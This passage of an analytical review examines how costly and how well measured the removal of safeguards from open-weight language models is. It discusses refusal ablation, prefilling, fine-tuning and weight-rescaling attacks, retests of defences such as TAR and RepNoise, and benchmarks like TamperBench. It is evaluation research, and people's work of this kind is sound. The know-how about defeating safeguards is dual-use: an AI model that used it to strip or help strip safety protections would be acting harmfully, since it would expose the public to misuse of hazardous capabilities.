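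Anthropic competes with Z.ai and does not publish its own weights. Vonk notes that GLM-5.3 is a cheap rival and that the analysis ends by asking governments to test the model's successors. *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk* (Newsroom America, 2026) places the analysis in a wider dispute, in which Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argues for more open American models and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues for caution. Anthropic's position gives it a reason to look hard for a cheap way to remove the safeguards and to publish what it finds. The figure is still useful, because anyone with enough hardware can download the weights and try to repeat the result, and a rival that searches hard is likely to produce a tighter upper bound on the cost than a developer with a reason to stop early.

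The interest matters more for the description of the safeguards. According to Vonk, Z.ai says it held the weights back for two weeks after launch to finish its safety evaluation and hardening, which Anthropic's analysis does not mention. The original model refused over 90% of clearly harmful requests, so it had safeguards of some kind. "Without meaningful safeguards" is a judgement about how easily they were removed, and readers can make that judgement from the numbers.

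### Converting GPU-hours into dollars

Both GLM-5.3 estimates imply a price of $2 per GPU-hour. At $3, the same attacks on the same model would cost $6,600 and $1,800. The next table applies both prices to all the experiments that report GPU time.

| Removal | GPU-hours | At $2 an hour | At $3 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.08 | $0.17 | $0.25 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.75 | $1.50 | $2.25 |
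| Llama-2-13B-Chat | 1 | $2 | $3 |
| GLM-5.3, estimate for an experienced team | 600 | $1,200 | $1,800 |
| GLM-5.3, as carried out | 2,200 | $4,400 | $6,600 |

Using one hourly price removes some false differences. Volkov's limits of $0.50 for the small model and $2.50 for the large one would allow for $6 and about $3.30 an hour, and these rates differ only because the limits are round numbers. If a developer reports GPU-hours, the type of processor and the date, readers can recalculate the cost when prices change. If the report gives only dollars, nobody can tell after a year whether a new, lower figure reflects a better attack or cheaper computing.

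GPU-hours are not a uniform unit either, because processors differ in speed. Volkov removed the refusals of Llama 3 8B in 5 minutes on an A100, a data-centre processor, and in 30 minutes on the much weaker T4, which Google lends free of charge to users of its online notebooks. The removal on the T4 took six times as many GPU-hours, even though it was free.

The largest of these figures, 2,200 GPU-hours for GLM-5.3, is still small compared with the compute needed to train a model. Volkov calculates that training LLaMA 65B took more than 116 years of GPU time, while 2,200 GPU-hours is about three months on one GPU. An attacker who rents many GPUs at once can finish much sooner.

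### What the bill leaves out

Failed trials are the most obvious omission. Volkov's times appear to describe runs that worked, and the paper mentions that refusal ablation needs no training but does need computing to search for good settings. The two GLM-5.3 figures give a rough idea of how much this can matter. If an experienced team could save 1,600 of the 2,200 GPU-hours, nearly three quarters of the original computing went on work that such a team would have skipped, presumably in large part failed experiments. A price that includes the search better reflects the cost of a first attempt, while one that excludes it is closer to the cost of a repeat. Comparing the two kinds of price makes the model whose price includes the search look safer than it is.

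Training data can also take more work to prepare than its size suggests. Yang and colleagues drew their hundred examples from a pool of more than 23,000 question-and-answer pairs written by language models, then checked the hundred by hand and corrected their grammar. Their figure of one GPU-hour covers none of this. Qi and colleagues sampled from a public dataset instead, so they had less to write, but they still checked the examples by hand.

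None of the dollar figures above includes wages, which are probably the largest missing cost. If an engineer who earns $100 an hour spends two working weeks on a removal, the labour costs $8,000, nearly twice the computing bill for GLM-5.3. For Llama 3 70B, at $2.50 of computing, a single hour of the engineer's time would multiply the total by about 40. Leaving out wages matters little for a hobbyist working unpaid, but it matters a good deal in an assessment of criminal groups that would have to hire someone.

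The attacker must then run the model. Llama 3 8B works on modest hardware, but Vonk writes that GLM-5.3 comes in 141 files and requires data-centre machines. If it needed eight processors at $2 an hour each, hosting would cost $16 an hour. At that rate, continuous use would exceed the $4,400 cost of removal in under twelve days, and the experienced team's $1,200 in about three. In one test, the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash took eight hours to turn a known Chrome flaw into a working attack, which would have cost $20.40 at the prices Z.ai charges for its own service. An attacker who rents machines to run a copy without safeguards would probably pay more, because a commercial service spreads the cost of its hardware over many customers.

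### First-remover cost and later-user cost

All the prices so far are first-remover costs, which are what someone pays to remove a model's safeguards when nobody has done it before. The later-user cost is what everyone else pays once a copy without safeguards is online, and it covers only downloading and running the model.

The kind of fine-tuning that Volkov used stores its changes in an add-on file of less than 100 megabytes, which anyone with a copy of Llama 3 can attach to switch off the refusals at once. Lermen and colleagues did not publish their altered weights or training data, partly to prevent this. That kept their work from lowering anyone else's costs, but other people could still do the same thing and share the result. Volkov reports that a high-quality stripped version of Llama 3 70B was publicly available 20 days after release. Vonk reports that it took days for GLM-5.3.

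A high removal cost achieves less when the stripped model can be shared. If one person spends $4,400 and a thousand people use the result, the removal costs $4.40 per user. A defence that made removal ten times as expensive would raise this to $44, which would hardly discourage anyone who can afford the hardware to run GLM-5.3. The defence would help much more if it deterred every person who was both able to strip the model and willing to publish it. Protection for the public at large therefore depends on how much the most determined publisher will spend. That person may not intend any harm, since some people strip models because they find the refusals annoying.

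First-remover cost remains useful before a release, when no stripped copy exists and the developer is deciding whether to publish the weights. It also matters to an attacker who distrusts public copies because whoever altered the weights could have damaged the model or hidden something in it. A public copy may also lack what a particular attacker needs. Many people want refusals removed, but few would pay to restore knowledge of a narrow hazardous subject that the developer had filtered out, and those few might have reasons to keep the result to themselves.

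A developer could publish both costs after release, along with the date on which a copy without the safeguards first appeared. The delay would be poor evidence of tamper resistance on its own, because it also depends on how many people a model's popularity attracts to try removing them. An obscure model may go untouched for months because nobody has tried.

### Whether AI agents remove the need for expertise

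The published prices also apply only to people who already know how to remove safeguards. AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision, might supply that knowledge. Removing safeguards involves a lot of routine engineering, such as renting machines, installing software, diagnosing crashed runs and checking the output. If an agent can do all this on instruction, the labour and skill left out of the published prices would cost only as much as running the agent.

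Some evidence suggests that removal required little skill to begin with. Volkov used standard industrial tools and concluded that it takes few specialist resources. Experience clearly still helps with large models, and going by the GLM-5.3 figures, it saves roughly 1,600 GPU-hours, or $3,200 at $2 an hour. An agent that worked as efficiently as an experienced team could save an inexperienced team about that much computing, minus the agent's own running costs, plus an unknown amount of labour.

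There is also evidence that agents can do technical work that looks harder than removing a model's safeguards with published techniques. Vonk describes a session in which an Anthropic researcher set GLM-5.3 to work on a popular browser for a day and gave it less than an hour of attention. The model found several unknown flaws and combined them into a web page that could read files from a visitor's computer.

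But the session shows that an agent saved an expert's time, not that it replaced the expertise, because a security researcher chose the target and could tell whether the result was real. None of the removal experiments compared beginners with and without an agent. A direct test would give both groups the same model, harmfulness threshold and utility constraint, then record how many succeeded and how many hours and dollars they spent. Until someone runs that test, the claim that agents have reduced the expertise needed for removal is a plausible inference from related tasks. An agent's own refusals would be a weak obstacle, since an attacker could use an open-weight agent whose safeguards someone had already removed.

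For ordinary refusals the answer may not matter much, because a later user needs no skill in removal. It matters more for models with defences that nobody has yet defeated in public. The steep-loss-surface defence of Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, for example, depends partly on attackers not knowing how to undo it. If an agent could read their paper and carry out the countermeasure, the defence would stop only accidents and attackers who lacked the extra memory and time.

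## Claims of resistance and what happened when others tested them

Researchers who build tamper-resistant models usually report how many fine-tuning steps the safeguards withstood. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues made one of the boldest of these claims in August 2024, when they introduced a defence called Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR) in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. They wrote in the preprint's abstract that attackers could not remove TAR's safeguards "even after thousands of steps of fine-tuning". Ordinary safeguards, they wrote, broke down after a handful of steps.

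### Training against simulated attacks

TAR's main purpose is to keep a model from regaining hazardous knowledge. Tamirisa and colleagues first trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with an ordinary unlearning method, which pushes the model's internal representations of hazardous text towards random vectors. This step does not need to resist tampering, because a second stage is meant to add that resistance.

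The second stage rehearses the attack. In each of 750 rounds, the training software simulates attackers who fine-tune the model for 64 steps, then measures how much hazardous knowledge the attacked model has recovered. It adjusts the original weights so that the same attacks would recover less. In symbols, it looks for weights θ that minimise

$$\lambda_{\text{TR}}\cdot\mathbb{E}_{\text{attack}}\big[\mathcal{L}_{\text{TR}}(\text{attack}(\theta))\big]+\lambda_{\text{retain}}\cdot\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}(\theta)$$

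The first term averages over the simulated attacks and is small when the attacked model still lacks the knowledge. The second is small when the model still handles harmless text as it did before. The two λ values set the balance between the terms. Calculating exactly how a change in the original weights would alter the result of 64 further steps may not be feasible, so TAR treats the attack as a fixed shift in the weights and applies the correction calculated for the attacked model directly to the original one.

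The defence's success depended on how it defined a failed attack. An earlier defence aimed to make the attacker's prediction errors as large as possible. When Tamirisa and colleagues tried this, the errors became enormous for the first few steps of the simulated attack and then fell back to a low level. TAR instead trains the attacked model to be as uncertain as possible about the next word, which blocked the simulated attacks throughout. It also seemed to work on much longer attacks. In one test of 1,000 steps, about 16 times the length of the simulated attacks, the attacker's loss stopped falling after 200 steps and stayed high. The same attack on a model with an older unlearning method needed fewer than 20 steps to bring the loss down to the range where knowledge usually returns.

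### From thousands of steps to hundreds

The claim shrank when the conference version appeared in 2025.

| | Preprint, 2024 | Conference version, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Resistance claimed in the abstract | Thousands of steps | Hundreds of steps |
| Attacker's assumed limit | 1,000 to 5,000 steps | 500 steps |
| Number of attacks tested | Up to 28 | Up to 26 |
| Average biology accuracy after attack | 31.3% | 35.2% |

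The upper end of the attacker's assumed limit fell tenfold, while average accuracy after attack rose by only about four points. Anyone who copied the preprint's figure for that limit into a model card would have had to correct it within a year, and would have seen little sign of the problem in the average accuracy.

An average over attacks is a poor summary of resistance because an attacker needs only the easiest one that works. Two of the 28 attacks in the preprint used parameter-efficient fine-tuning, the family of methods that includes LoRA, and TAR did not withstand them. Tamirisa and colleagues reported this and thought that future work could easily fix it. If 26 attacks left a model at 25% accuracy, the level of guessing, and two others raised it to 65%, the average would be just under 28%. That would look like a nearly perfect defence, even though an attacker using either of those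 two methods could recover the knowledge.

The preprint also described a version of TAR for refusals, with much weaker results. After fine-tuning attacks, the defended model complied with 63.9% of harmful requests, compared with 72.5% for the same model without TAR. The step counts in the abstracts are therefore mostly evidence about safeguards that remove knowledge, although both abstracts refer to safeguards in general.

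### The same attacks, run again

In December 2024, between the two versions, Qi, Wei and colleagues published a retest of TAR and an earlier defence, RepNoise, in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. RepNoise pushes a model's representations of harmful questions and answers towards random noise. Its developers, led by Domenic Rosati, had reported that a defended Llama-2-7B-Chat still refused more than 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples. Qi, Wei and colleagues tested the weights that each team had released and, in most tests, used only the kinds of attack that the team had claimed its defence could withstand.

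In their first test of RepNoise, Qi, Wei and colleagues shuffled the training examples but otherwise used the developers' own code, data and settings. The original code had presented the examples in a fixed order, so repeating an attack always gave the same result. The researchers ran each attack five times with different random seeds. At two of the three learning rates (which control the size of each training step), the most harmful of the five resulting models was almost as harmful as Llama-2-7B-Chat without the defence.

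Repeating the attacks also defeated TAR. Its developers had reported that two of the attacks failed completely and that a third raised accuracy on the WMDP biology questions to only about 45%. When Qi, Wei and colleagues ran each of these attacks five times, the best run exceeded 60% in all three cases, close to the accuracy of the original Llama model. The developers' published results for both defences fell within the range of the new runs, so the developers had not misreported them. But each was only one result from a wide range, and an attacker can repeat an attack and keep the best run.

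An attack that works in one run out of three will work at least once in five runs about 87% of the time. Making five runs multiplies the attacker's computing bill by five at most. Five runs of 1,000 steps do add up to 5,000 steps, the length of the longest attacks in the preprint, so TAR arguably still made the attacker do more work, but Qi, Wei and colleagues also found attacks that did not need repeating. Replacing the developers' custom training software with a widely used standard program made attacks on both defences more reliable. With a small change in how the learning rate varied, the attack on TAR also became more reliable, consistently restoring most of the model's biology accuracy within 1,000 steps.

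They also found a likely reason. TAR seemed to make the first few steps of fine-tuning unstable, with gradients so large that the attacker's own updates damaged the model. An attack that avoided this initial instability proceeded normally. Tamirisa and colleagues had found a similar flaw in the earlier defence, which obstructed only the start of an attack. The 64-step simulations may have taught the model to resist a certain style of training more than recovery in general.

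The first released version of TAR had kept some of its biology knowledge. It scored about 25% on the biology questions when graded only on the answer letter it rated most likely. When Qi, Wei and colleagues put the same questions in Llama's usual chat format and had people or GPT-4o read the full answers, accuracy rose above 45% without any fine-tuning. At the developers' request, most of the retest used a second version, which no longer had this problem but had become oversensitive to harmless biology questions.

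Fine-tuning on harmless data also weakened the safeguards. Training the TAR model on text that its safeguard was not meant to affect restored much of its accuracy on the hazardous subject, and 100 harmless examples largely restored the RepNoise model's tendency to answer harmful questions. These attacks used no harmful examples, so a model card that listed only the number of harmful examples used would not capture them. The results also suggest that the two methods hid the hazardous knowledge instead of removing it.

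Qi, Wei and colleagues acknowledge that such defences may make safeguards harder for some attackers to remove. They showed that a suitable attack defeats TAR within 1,000 steps, but a more skilled attacker might need far fewer, so their results do not establish how many steps TAR withstands.

### How much of the gap is a matter of units

Casper and colleagues compare different units when they describe a gap across the field between the thousands or tens of thousands of training examples in developers' papers and the several hundred training steps in outsiders' tests. One pass through 10,000 examples takes about 313 steps in batches of 32, or about 156 in batches of 64. A developer who reports 10,000 examples and an outsider who reports 300 steps may therefore have measured the same resistance.

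Differences in units don't fully explain the gap between the claims and the retests, because the gap remained in two cases where the units matched. The claims for TAR were in steps, and the retest broke it within 1,000 steps. The RepNoise retest used the same numbers of examples as the developers had.

The figure of "several hundred" steps is loose because Casper and colleagues draw it from more than a dozen papers that differ in their models, training data and definitions of success. Outsiders who fail to break a defence probably have less to publish than those who succeed, so published results may make defences look somewhat weaker than they are. However, Casper and colleagues note that methods that survive repeated fine-tuning tend to damage a model's general knowledge and fluency, which may make a high step count less valuable to the model's users.

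### Leaving the hazardous text out

All these defences change a model that has already learned the hazardous material. O'Brien and colleagues instead filtered that material out of the training data. They used a language model to extract key terms from 24,453 scientific papers and other documents related to biological threats, then searched the training data for those terms. Nearly 92% of the training documents contained fewer than two of the terms and passed without further checks. The strictest filter removed all the others. A milder filter sent some of them to a small classifier, trained on expert-labelled examples to distinguish hazardous biology from ordinary biology, and kept those classified as harmless. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing used to train the model.

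O'Brien and colleagues then had to make sure that the benchmark measured knowledge. Always choosing the longest answer gets 46% of the standard WMDP biology questions right, so a model could seem to have recovered hazardous knowledge when it had only learned patterns in how the test was written. They removed the questions that three other models could answer from the answer choices alone, which left 868. In a second test, they had the model rate each possible answer without seeing the others.

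The attack ran for 10,000 steps, which took it through the biothreat documents twice. A table in *Deep Ignorance* compares the attack with those in ten earlier papers on models with at least a billion parameters, including the TAR paper. None of the earlier attacks used as many steps or as many different examples, and none had a higher product of steps and batch size. But O'Brien and colleagues warn that such attacks are hard to compare.

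In every tampering test but one, the filtered models resisted better than models protected by circuit breaking, an unlearning method that scrambles the processing of harmful text. The exception was an attack on the model's internal activations, which worked surprisingly well on the multiple-choice questions but not when the model had to rate answers separately. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia text quickly undid circuit breaking but did not restore the hazardous knowledge in the filtered models. O'Brien and colleagues report that filtering withstood more than ten times as much fine-tuning as the methods they compared it with.

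The 10,000-step attack took about 17 hours on two GPUs, or 34 GPU-hours, which would cost $68 at $2 an hour. O'Brien and colleagues call 10,000 steps "not a very large amount", since anyone who can run 100 steps can probably run thousands more at little extra cost. They expect training data to be the main obstacle. The WMDP questions and accompanying documents cost more than $200,000 to create, and an attacker might have to spend tens of thousands of dollars to collect good material on dangerous subjects. If they are right, a developer who filters its data should report the cost of the data an attacker would need. But nobody has measured how an attack's success depends on the effort put into the data, so for now any such figure would be a guess.

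The result is also limited in scope. The models were small, had no chat training and were weaker than other open-weight models of their size. Filtering seems to work for precise scientific knowledge but not for general tendencies. O'Brien and colleagues tested another team's models, which had been trained on data filtered for toxic and harmful text, and found that they were not consistently harder to attack by fine-tuning than unfiltered ones. None of their own models, including those with both filtering and circuit breaking, withstood an attacker who combined fine-tuning with relevant documents in the prompt.

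O'Brien and colleagues ran the fine-tuning attack four times and plotted the average, with a band showing the spread between runs. Given the TAR retest, the result of the most successful run would have been more useful. They did expect that other attacks on their models could succeed more than their own had.

### Rescaling the filtered model

In October 2026, Rosati and colleagues tested one such attack on the strictly filtered model and its unfiltered counterpart. They rescaled some of each model's weights without changing its outputs, which can speed up or slow down training (see the section on what a measured cost can prove). The rescaling takes one pass through those weights and requires no data. They then fine-tuned each version on WMDP biology questions for 293 steps, with three random seeds.

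| Model | Accuracy on the training questions | Accuracy on unseen questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered, as released | 68.9% | 60.0% |
| Filtered, as released | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Filtered, rescaled to learn faster | 69.3% | 54.0% |
| Unfiltered, rescaled to learn more slowly | 61.5% | 42.7% |

As released, the filtered model scored about 10 points lower than the unfiltered one on the training questions. Rescaling closed this gap completely. It could also slow the unfiltered model, which then scored slightly lower on unseen questions than the filtered model as released. An evaluator who saw only these two scores might have concluded that the unfiltered model had the better safeguard, although its developers had never withheld any hazardous text from it.

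Rosati and colleagues go further in their introduction, where they call the earlier findings of tamper resistance "simply artifacts of the parameterization". Later they limit the conclusion to these runs and this budget, and the evidence supports that narrower conclusion better.

The results on unseen questions, in the second column, are one reason for caution. A model can do well on its training questions by memorising the answers, so unseen questions are a better test of whether it has regained knowledge of the subject. On unseen questions, rescaling reduced the gap between the filtered and unfiltered models from 14.7 points to 6. The filtered model may therefore still know less, but with only three seeds, the remaining gap could also be chance. The near-tie on the training questions could be chance too. The rescaled filtered model's results varied between seeds with a standard deviation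 of 4.4 points, so a true difference of five points in either direction would be compatible with the data.

The comparison was also uneven because the filtered model had been sped up by rescaling, while the unfiltered model was in its original form. An attacker could try rescaling either one. To find out whether filtering makes recovery harder, a tester would search for the fastest version of each model and compare them.

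Rosati and colleagues have shown that the filtered model's disadvantage early in training can be removed with almost no compute. The largest open question is whether a rescaled model would also catch up over thousands of steps on the original documents, or level off because it lacks background that the unfiltered model has. The 293-step test can't answer this, because it ran for about 3% of the original attack's 10,000 steps and used exam questions instead of scientific documents. Answering it requires a longer run, and repeating the original attack on the rescaled model would take just 34 more GPU-hours per run.

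### Attacks that take no steps

Some attacks involve no fine-tuning. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, tested refusal ablation and prefilling, in which the attacker writes the beginning of the model's answer. They used both attacks against TAR and against SEAM, a defence meant to make harmful fine-tuning ruin the model's general ability. According to their abstract, attack success rates rose from below 10% to between 16% and 96%, depending on the defence, the model and the set of test requests.

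The next table gives their results for refusal ablation on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with the attack success rate before and after.

| Test requests | No added defence | SEAM | TAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 13% to 85% | 2% to 73% | 5% to 26% |
| AdvBench | 5% to 97% | 0% to 96% | 4% to 62% |
| HarmBench | 7% to 97% | 1% to 93% | 29% to 33% |

SEAM made the model refuse more often before the attack but hardly protected it on two of the three sets. TAR did better, but its results are less certain. It already complied with 29% of the HarmBench requests before any attack, so "below 10%" does not hold there. A second table in the paper, which varies the size of the attacker's search, also gives 77% for the same attack on TAR where the first gives 33%. Kuo and colleagues trained their own copies of both defences. Their TAR was the version for refusals, for which its developers had claimed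 only a modest benefit, so the findings are weaker evidence about whether TAR can suppress hazardous knowledge.

The results depended heavily on how many variants of the attack were tried. On an 8-billion-parameter model, Kuo and colleagues tried 96 variants of refusal ablation and counted a request as answered if any of the 96 altered models answered it. This standard is generous to the attacker, who in practice would have to keep many altered models and look through their answers. With a single variant, chosen because it had worked best on a separate set of requests, the success rate against SEAM was 84% on AdvBench but only 8% on HarmBench. With five variants, the HarmBench figure rose to 90%. An evaluator who tried only one variant could therefore have reported that SEAM resisted refusal ablation on HarmBench.

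Kuo and colleagues also propose adding simulated refusal ablation to the defence's training as a remedy, which lowers attack success rates by 10% to 20%. This extends TAR's approach to one more attack, but the resulting model may well be vulnerable to attacks that its developers did not simulate.

*Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, a 2026 ICML workshop paper, supports the same conclusion with different models. It covers a 1.7-billion-parameter model whose developers had built safety into its pretraining, a 1-billion-parameter Llama with a self-destructive safeguard, and the general-purpose Qwen3.5-9B. The study used two kinds of attack that involve no training: refusal ablation, and malicious instructions combined with prefilling. Harmful answers increased substantially, and the paper recommends that developers test prompts, internal representations and weights before releasing a model.

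Refusal ablation requires no fine-tuning, so the number of fine-tuning steps that a defence such as TAR or SEAM can withstand is irrelevant to an attacker who uses it. The step count is more informative when a model lacks the relevant knowledge, because removing refusals does not teach it anything.

### What a step count can say in a model card

A step count, like a price, is an upper bound on what is needed to remove the safeguards if the attack succeeded. If the attack had still failed after 10,000 steps, the number shows only where the evaluator stopped. "Resists 10,000 steps" therefore describes how long one failed attack ran, rather than a property of the model such as its number of parameters.

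A developer could avoid the confusion by reporting the specific test and its result, for example that four runs of a named attack on a given dataset, each 10,000 steps long, did not raise accuracy on unseen questions above a stated level. The retests show which details can change the result. The report should give the number of random seeds and the attacker's best result, because five runs were enough to overturn the published results for TAR. It should also give the batch size so that readers can convert steps into examples. The search budget should count rescaled versions of the model as well as attack settings. If the safeguard is refusal, the report should start with the result of an attack that requires no training, since an attacker would probably try that first.

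The entry also needs a date, and someone has to revise it when retesters find a faster attack. Qi, Wei and colleagues found one against TAR within four months of its preprint.

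## Comparisons of many models under one protocol

The developers of TAR, RepNoise and SEAM each chose the attacks they tested against, so nobody can rank the three defences by their published figures. Hossain and colleagues built TamperBench, a benchmark that runs the same attacks on every model, which should solve this problem. They ran it on 21 open-weight models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, including several versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with added defences.

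Each model faced nine types of attack. Six fine-tune the model on harmful examples, two fine-tune it on harmless text, and one leaves the weights alone and manipulates the numbers that represent the prompt inside the model. For each type of fine-tuning attack, a search program tried 40 configurations, moving towards those that made the model more harmful. The ninth attack had only one configuration because each run used seven to eight times the resources of a fine-tuning run. In total, there were 321 attack runs per model and about 6,700 across all models.

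Under the utility constraint, an attack may lower a model's original score by at most a tenth on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam with ten answer options per question. Among the configurations that pass, Hossain and colleagues report the one with the highest harmfulness score on StrongREJECT. To save computing, they used only 140 MMLU-Pro questions. A model that scores 44% gets about 62 right, so it can lose about six correct answers and still pass. Chance on a few questions can therefore determine whether a configuration passes.

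### Why the worst-case scores barely rank the models

The worst-case score is a model's highest harmfulness under any of the nine attacks. It was above 0.74 for all 21 models and between 0.86 and 0.90 for the undefended models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. These scores are strong evidence about open-weight models in general, since none of the models kept its safeguards, but they are nearly useless for ranking the models.

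One reason is sampling error. StrongREJECT averages the grades of 313 answers. If we assume, for illustration, that those grades had a standard deviation of 0.25, the margin of error would be about 0.03 either way, and the gap between 0.86 and 0.90 could easily be due to chance. Picking the highest of several hundred scores also favours configurations that scored well by chance on these particular requests. In an earlier version of the paper, Hossain and colleagues wrote that similarly small gaps might not be statistically significant.

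The other reason is that a search over many configurations hides differences in effort. Suppose the second configuration removes one model's safeguards and only the thirty-eighth removes another's. Both models get the same worst-case score, although the attacker had to try 19 times as many configurations for the second model. TamperBench logs its trials, so an evaluator could also publish how many configurations it took to reach a harmfulness of, say, 0.8. That number would better reflect the effort needed to remove the safeguards, though it would also depend on how early the search happened to try a configuration that worked.

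Small models tend to score a little lower because StrongREJECT also grades the quality of an answer, and a model with 0.6 billion parameters writes weak answers even when it complies. A developer who reported its low score as tamper resistance would be mistaking the model's lack of ability for stronger safeguards.

### A defence that beats only the weak attack

Whether a defence seems to work can depend on the strength of the attack. Booster is a defence that trains a model so that a single step of harmful fine-tuning achieves little. Hossain and colleagues applied it to Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and tested it with a deliberately weakened attack. Harmfulness after the attack fell from 0.56 without Booster to 0.07 with it. Under the strong attack, harmfulness stayed at 0.82 or more.

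The 0.07 was also measured under conditions that favoured the defender. Hossain and colleagues tried 30 configurations of the defence and looked for the one that did best against the weakened attack. They used the attack settings that had worked best on the undefended model, whereas a real attacker would choose settings after seeing the defended model. A developer could still write in a model card that Booster cuts harmfulness after fine-tuning by a factor of eight, and the claim would be accurate for this test.

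The weak-attack result still has some value, because many people who try to remove a model's safeguards will use default settings and give up early, and Booster might stop them. But readers can only interpret the result this way if the documentation gives the strong-attack score next to it.

### The benchmark has changed too

Results from different versions of TamperBench are not interchangeable. In the first version, the lowest worst-case score of any model was just above 0.68, compared with 0.74 in the current version. TAR lowered the worst-case score of Llama-3-8B-Instruct by 0.21 in the first version and by 0.12 in the current one.

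Hossain and colleagues strengthened the attacks between versions. Among other changes, they raised the number of examples in the basic harmful fine-tuning attack from 64 to 1,350 and allowed longer training runs. In an earlier side experiment on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, increasing the number of examples from 64 to 3,000 had raised the best result of one kind of fine-tuning from about 0.63 to about 0.70, while trying other optimizers had made no difference. Because the attacks changed, someone who compared a new model's current score with an old model's first-version score would wrongly conclude that the new model was easier to attack.

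### Scores after harmless fine-tuning

For the two attacks that use harmless data, Hossain and colleagues trained the models on text from books. Afterwards, the undefended Llama-3-8B-Instruct had an average harmfulness of 0.35, compared with 0.26 for a version defended with contrastive representation learning (CRL). CRL trains the model to represent harmful requests so similarly that it cannot answer them in detail. In the first version of the paper, CRL lowered the worst-case harmfulness under deliberate attack by only 0.01. A defence can therefore help somewhat when a business customises a model, even if it gives almost no protection against an attacker.

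The 0.35 score is better understood as a bad case of accidental erosion than as what a typical business should expect. Although the data was harmless, the search program still looked for the most harmful result among 40 configurations, and a business adapting a model for customer service would not choose its settings that way. Cao and colleagues trained their 138 versions without such a search, and their percentages measure something different from TamperBench's scores.

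### Other tests, other orders

Other tests of harmfulness may rank the same models differently than StrongREJECT does. Hossain and colleagues checked this on 48 model-attack pairs. For each pair, they measured how much the attack changed the model's results on several tests, then calculated rank correlations between the tests. A correlation of 1 means that two tests rank the changes identically, and 0 means that their rankings are unrelated.

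| Test compared with StrongREJECT | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| JailbreakBench, a set of 100 harmful requests | 0.71 |
| The chemical, biological and cyber questions of Dombrowski and colleagues | 0.66 |
| A test based on Meta's and OpenAI's usage policies | 0.54 |

If the results follow roughly a bell curve, correlations of this size mean that two tests would disagree about which attack did more damage for between a quarter and a third of randomly chosen pairs of attacks. The tests can tell a severe attack from a mild one, but they can't reliably rank models whose scores differ by a few hundredths.

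The choice of benchmark also matters for the utility constraint, as it did for Volkov's Llama 3. When an attack cut the MMLU-Pro score by at least 10%, scores for following instructions, conversation, mathematics and one of the coding tests also fell in at least 79% of cases. Scores on LAB-Bench, which tests practical biology research skills, were unrelated to MMLU-Pro scores. An attack could therefore satisfy the usual MMLU-Pro constraint and still ruin the model's laboratory skills, or fail the constraint and leave those skills intact.

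Hossain and colleagues also graded the answers with a second judge, a smaller model that anyone can run locally. Their main results come from GPT-4o-mini applying the StrongREJECT rubric. Both judges found that Alibaba's finished Qwen3 models were less harmful after attack, on average, than the versions without chat and safety training, and that Meta's Llama models showed the opposite pattern. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the second judge was trained on scores from the rubric method and has probably learned any systematic error in the rubric.

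### Adding up resistance over the whole attack

Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TamperTest*, measure the model repeatedly during the attack instead of only at the end. They fine-tuned 11 models for 500 steps on biology texts and conversations, using four different attack datasets, and tested each model at the start and after every 100 steps. They then combined safety and ability in one number, the tamper resistance integral:

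$$\text{TRI}=\int_0^T \text{Safety}(t)\cdot\text{Capability}(t)\,dt$$

Here *t* is the training step and *T* is the length of the attack. Safety is the share of WMDP biology questions that the model gets wrong. Capability is its average accuracy on a test of school science, a test of common misconceptions, and MMLU. A longer attack would give a larger number under this formula, but the published values lie between 0.145 and 0.358, so they are evidently averages over the steps.

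Measuring a model throughout an attack shows when its safeguards fail, which a final test misses. For example, two models might both have a constant capability of 0.6 and a safety score that drops abruptly from 0.75 to 0.3, one at step 50 and the other at step 400. They look identical after 500 steps, but averaging the product of safety and capability over the attack gives 0.21 for the early failure and 0.40 for the late one. Multiplying the two at each step also prevents a model from scoring well because it was safe but useless early in the attack and capable but dangerous later.

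Multiplying safety by capability can also give a higher score to a model that loses part of its safeguard than to one that keeps it. Suppose one model has a safety of 0.9 throughout the attack and a capability of 0.2. Its score is 0.9 × 0.2, or 0.18. Another model has a capability of 0.6, and its safety falls evenly from 0.7 to 0.5 as the attacker restores its knowledge. Its average safety is 0.6, so its score is 0.36, twice as high as the first model's. This scoring may be reasonable for a developer choosing a defence, who also needs a capable model, but it is misleading as a measure of how hard the safeguard is to remove.

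The safety measure also counts ignorance of biology as safety. If every question had four options, a model that guessed would get about a quarter of them right, giving it a safety of 0.75, a capability of 0.25 and a score of 0.19. Meta's Llama 3.2 1B scored 0.194. A model that correctly answered 85% of the biology questions and 90% of the general ones would score 0.15 × 0.9, or 0.135. It would come last even if it refused every request for help with a weapon and no attack could change that, because the integral does not include refusals.

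Microsoft's small Phi-3-mini came first with 0.358. Dahlgren and Muhamed suggest that its carefully selected synthetic training data may have made it robust, by analogy with the filtered models of O'Brien and colleagues. Another possibility is that, even before the attacks, it knew less biology than its general ability would suggest. Reporting how far safety fell from its starting point would help separate these explanations.

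### How firm the TamperTest ranking is

Each TamperTest benchmark uses 100 questions, so a single accuracy near 50% has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. Every test uses the same 100 questions, so averaging over six measurements and four attacks reduces the error less than it would with new questions each time. Llama 3 8B with latent adversarial training, a defence that disturbs the model's internal activations during training, scored 0.321, compared with 0.316 for the undefended baseline. Dahlgren and Muhamed write that the defended model outperformed the baseline.

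That baseline was Llama 3.1 8B, which was released later than the model the defence had been added to, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the defence. The advantage of 0.005 is also smaller than the effect of an ordinary training choice. When Dahlgren and Muhamed halved the batch size for Llama 3.1 8B, its score fell from 0.314 to 0.292. They take this as a sign of stability, because the scores of all 11 models span 0.213. The result supports the distinction between the top and bottom of the table, but a change of 0.022 is enough to alter the order in the middle, where four models score between 0.297 and 0.321.

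### TAR in both benchmarks

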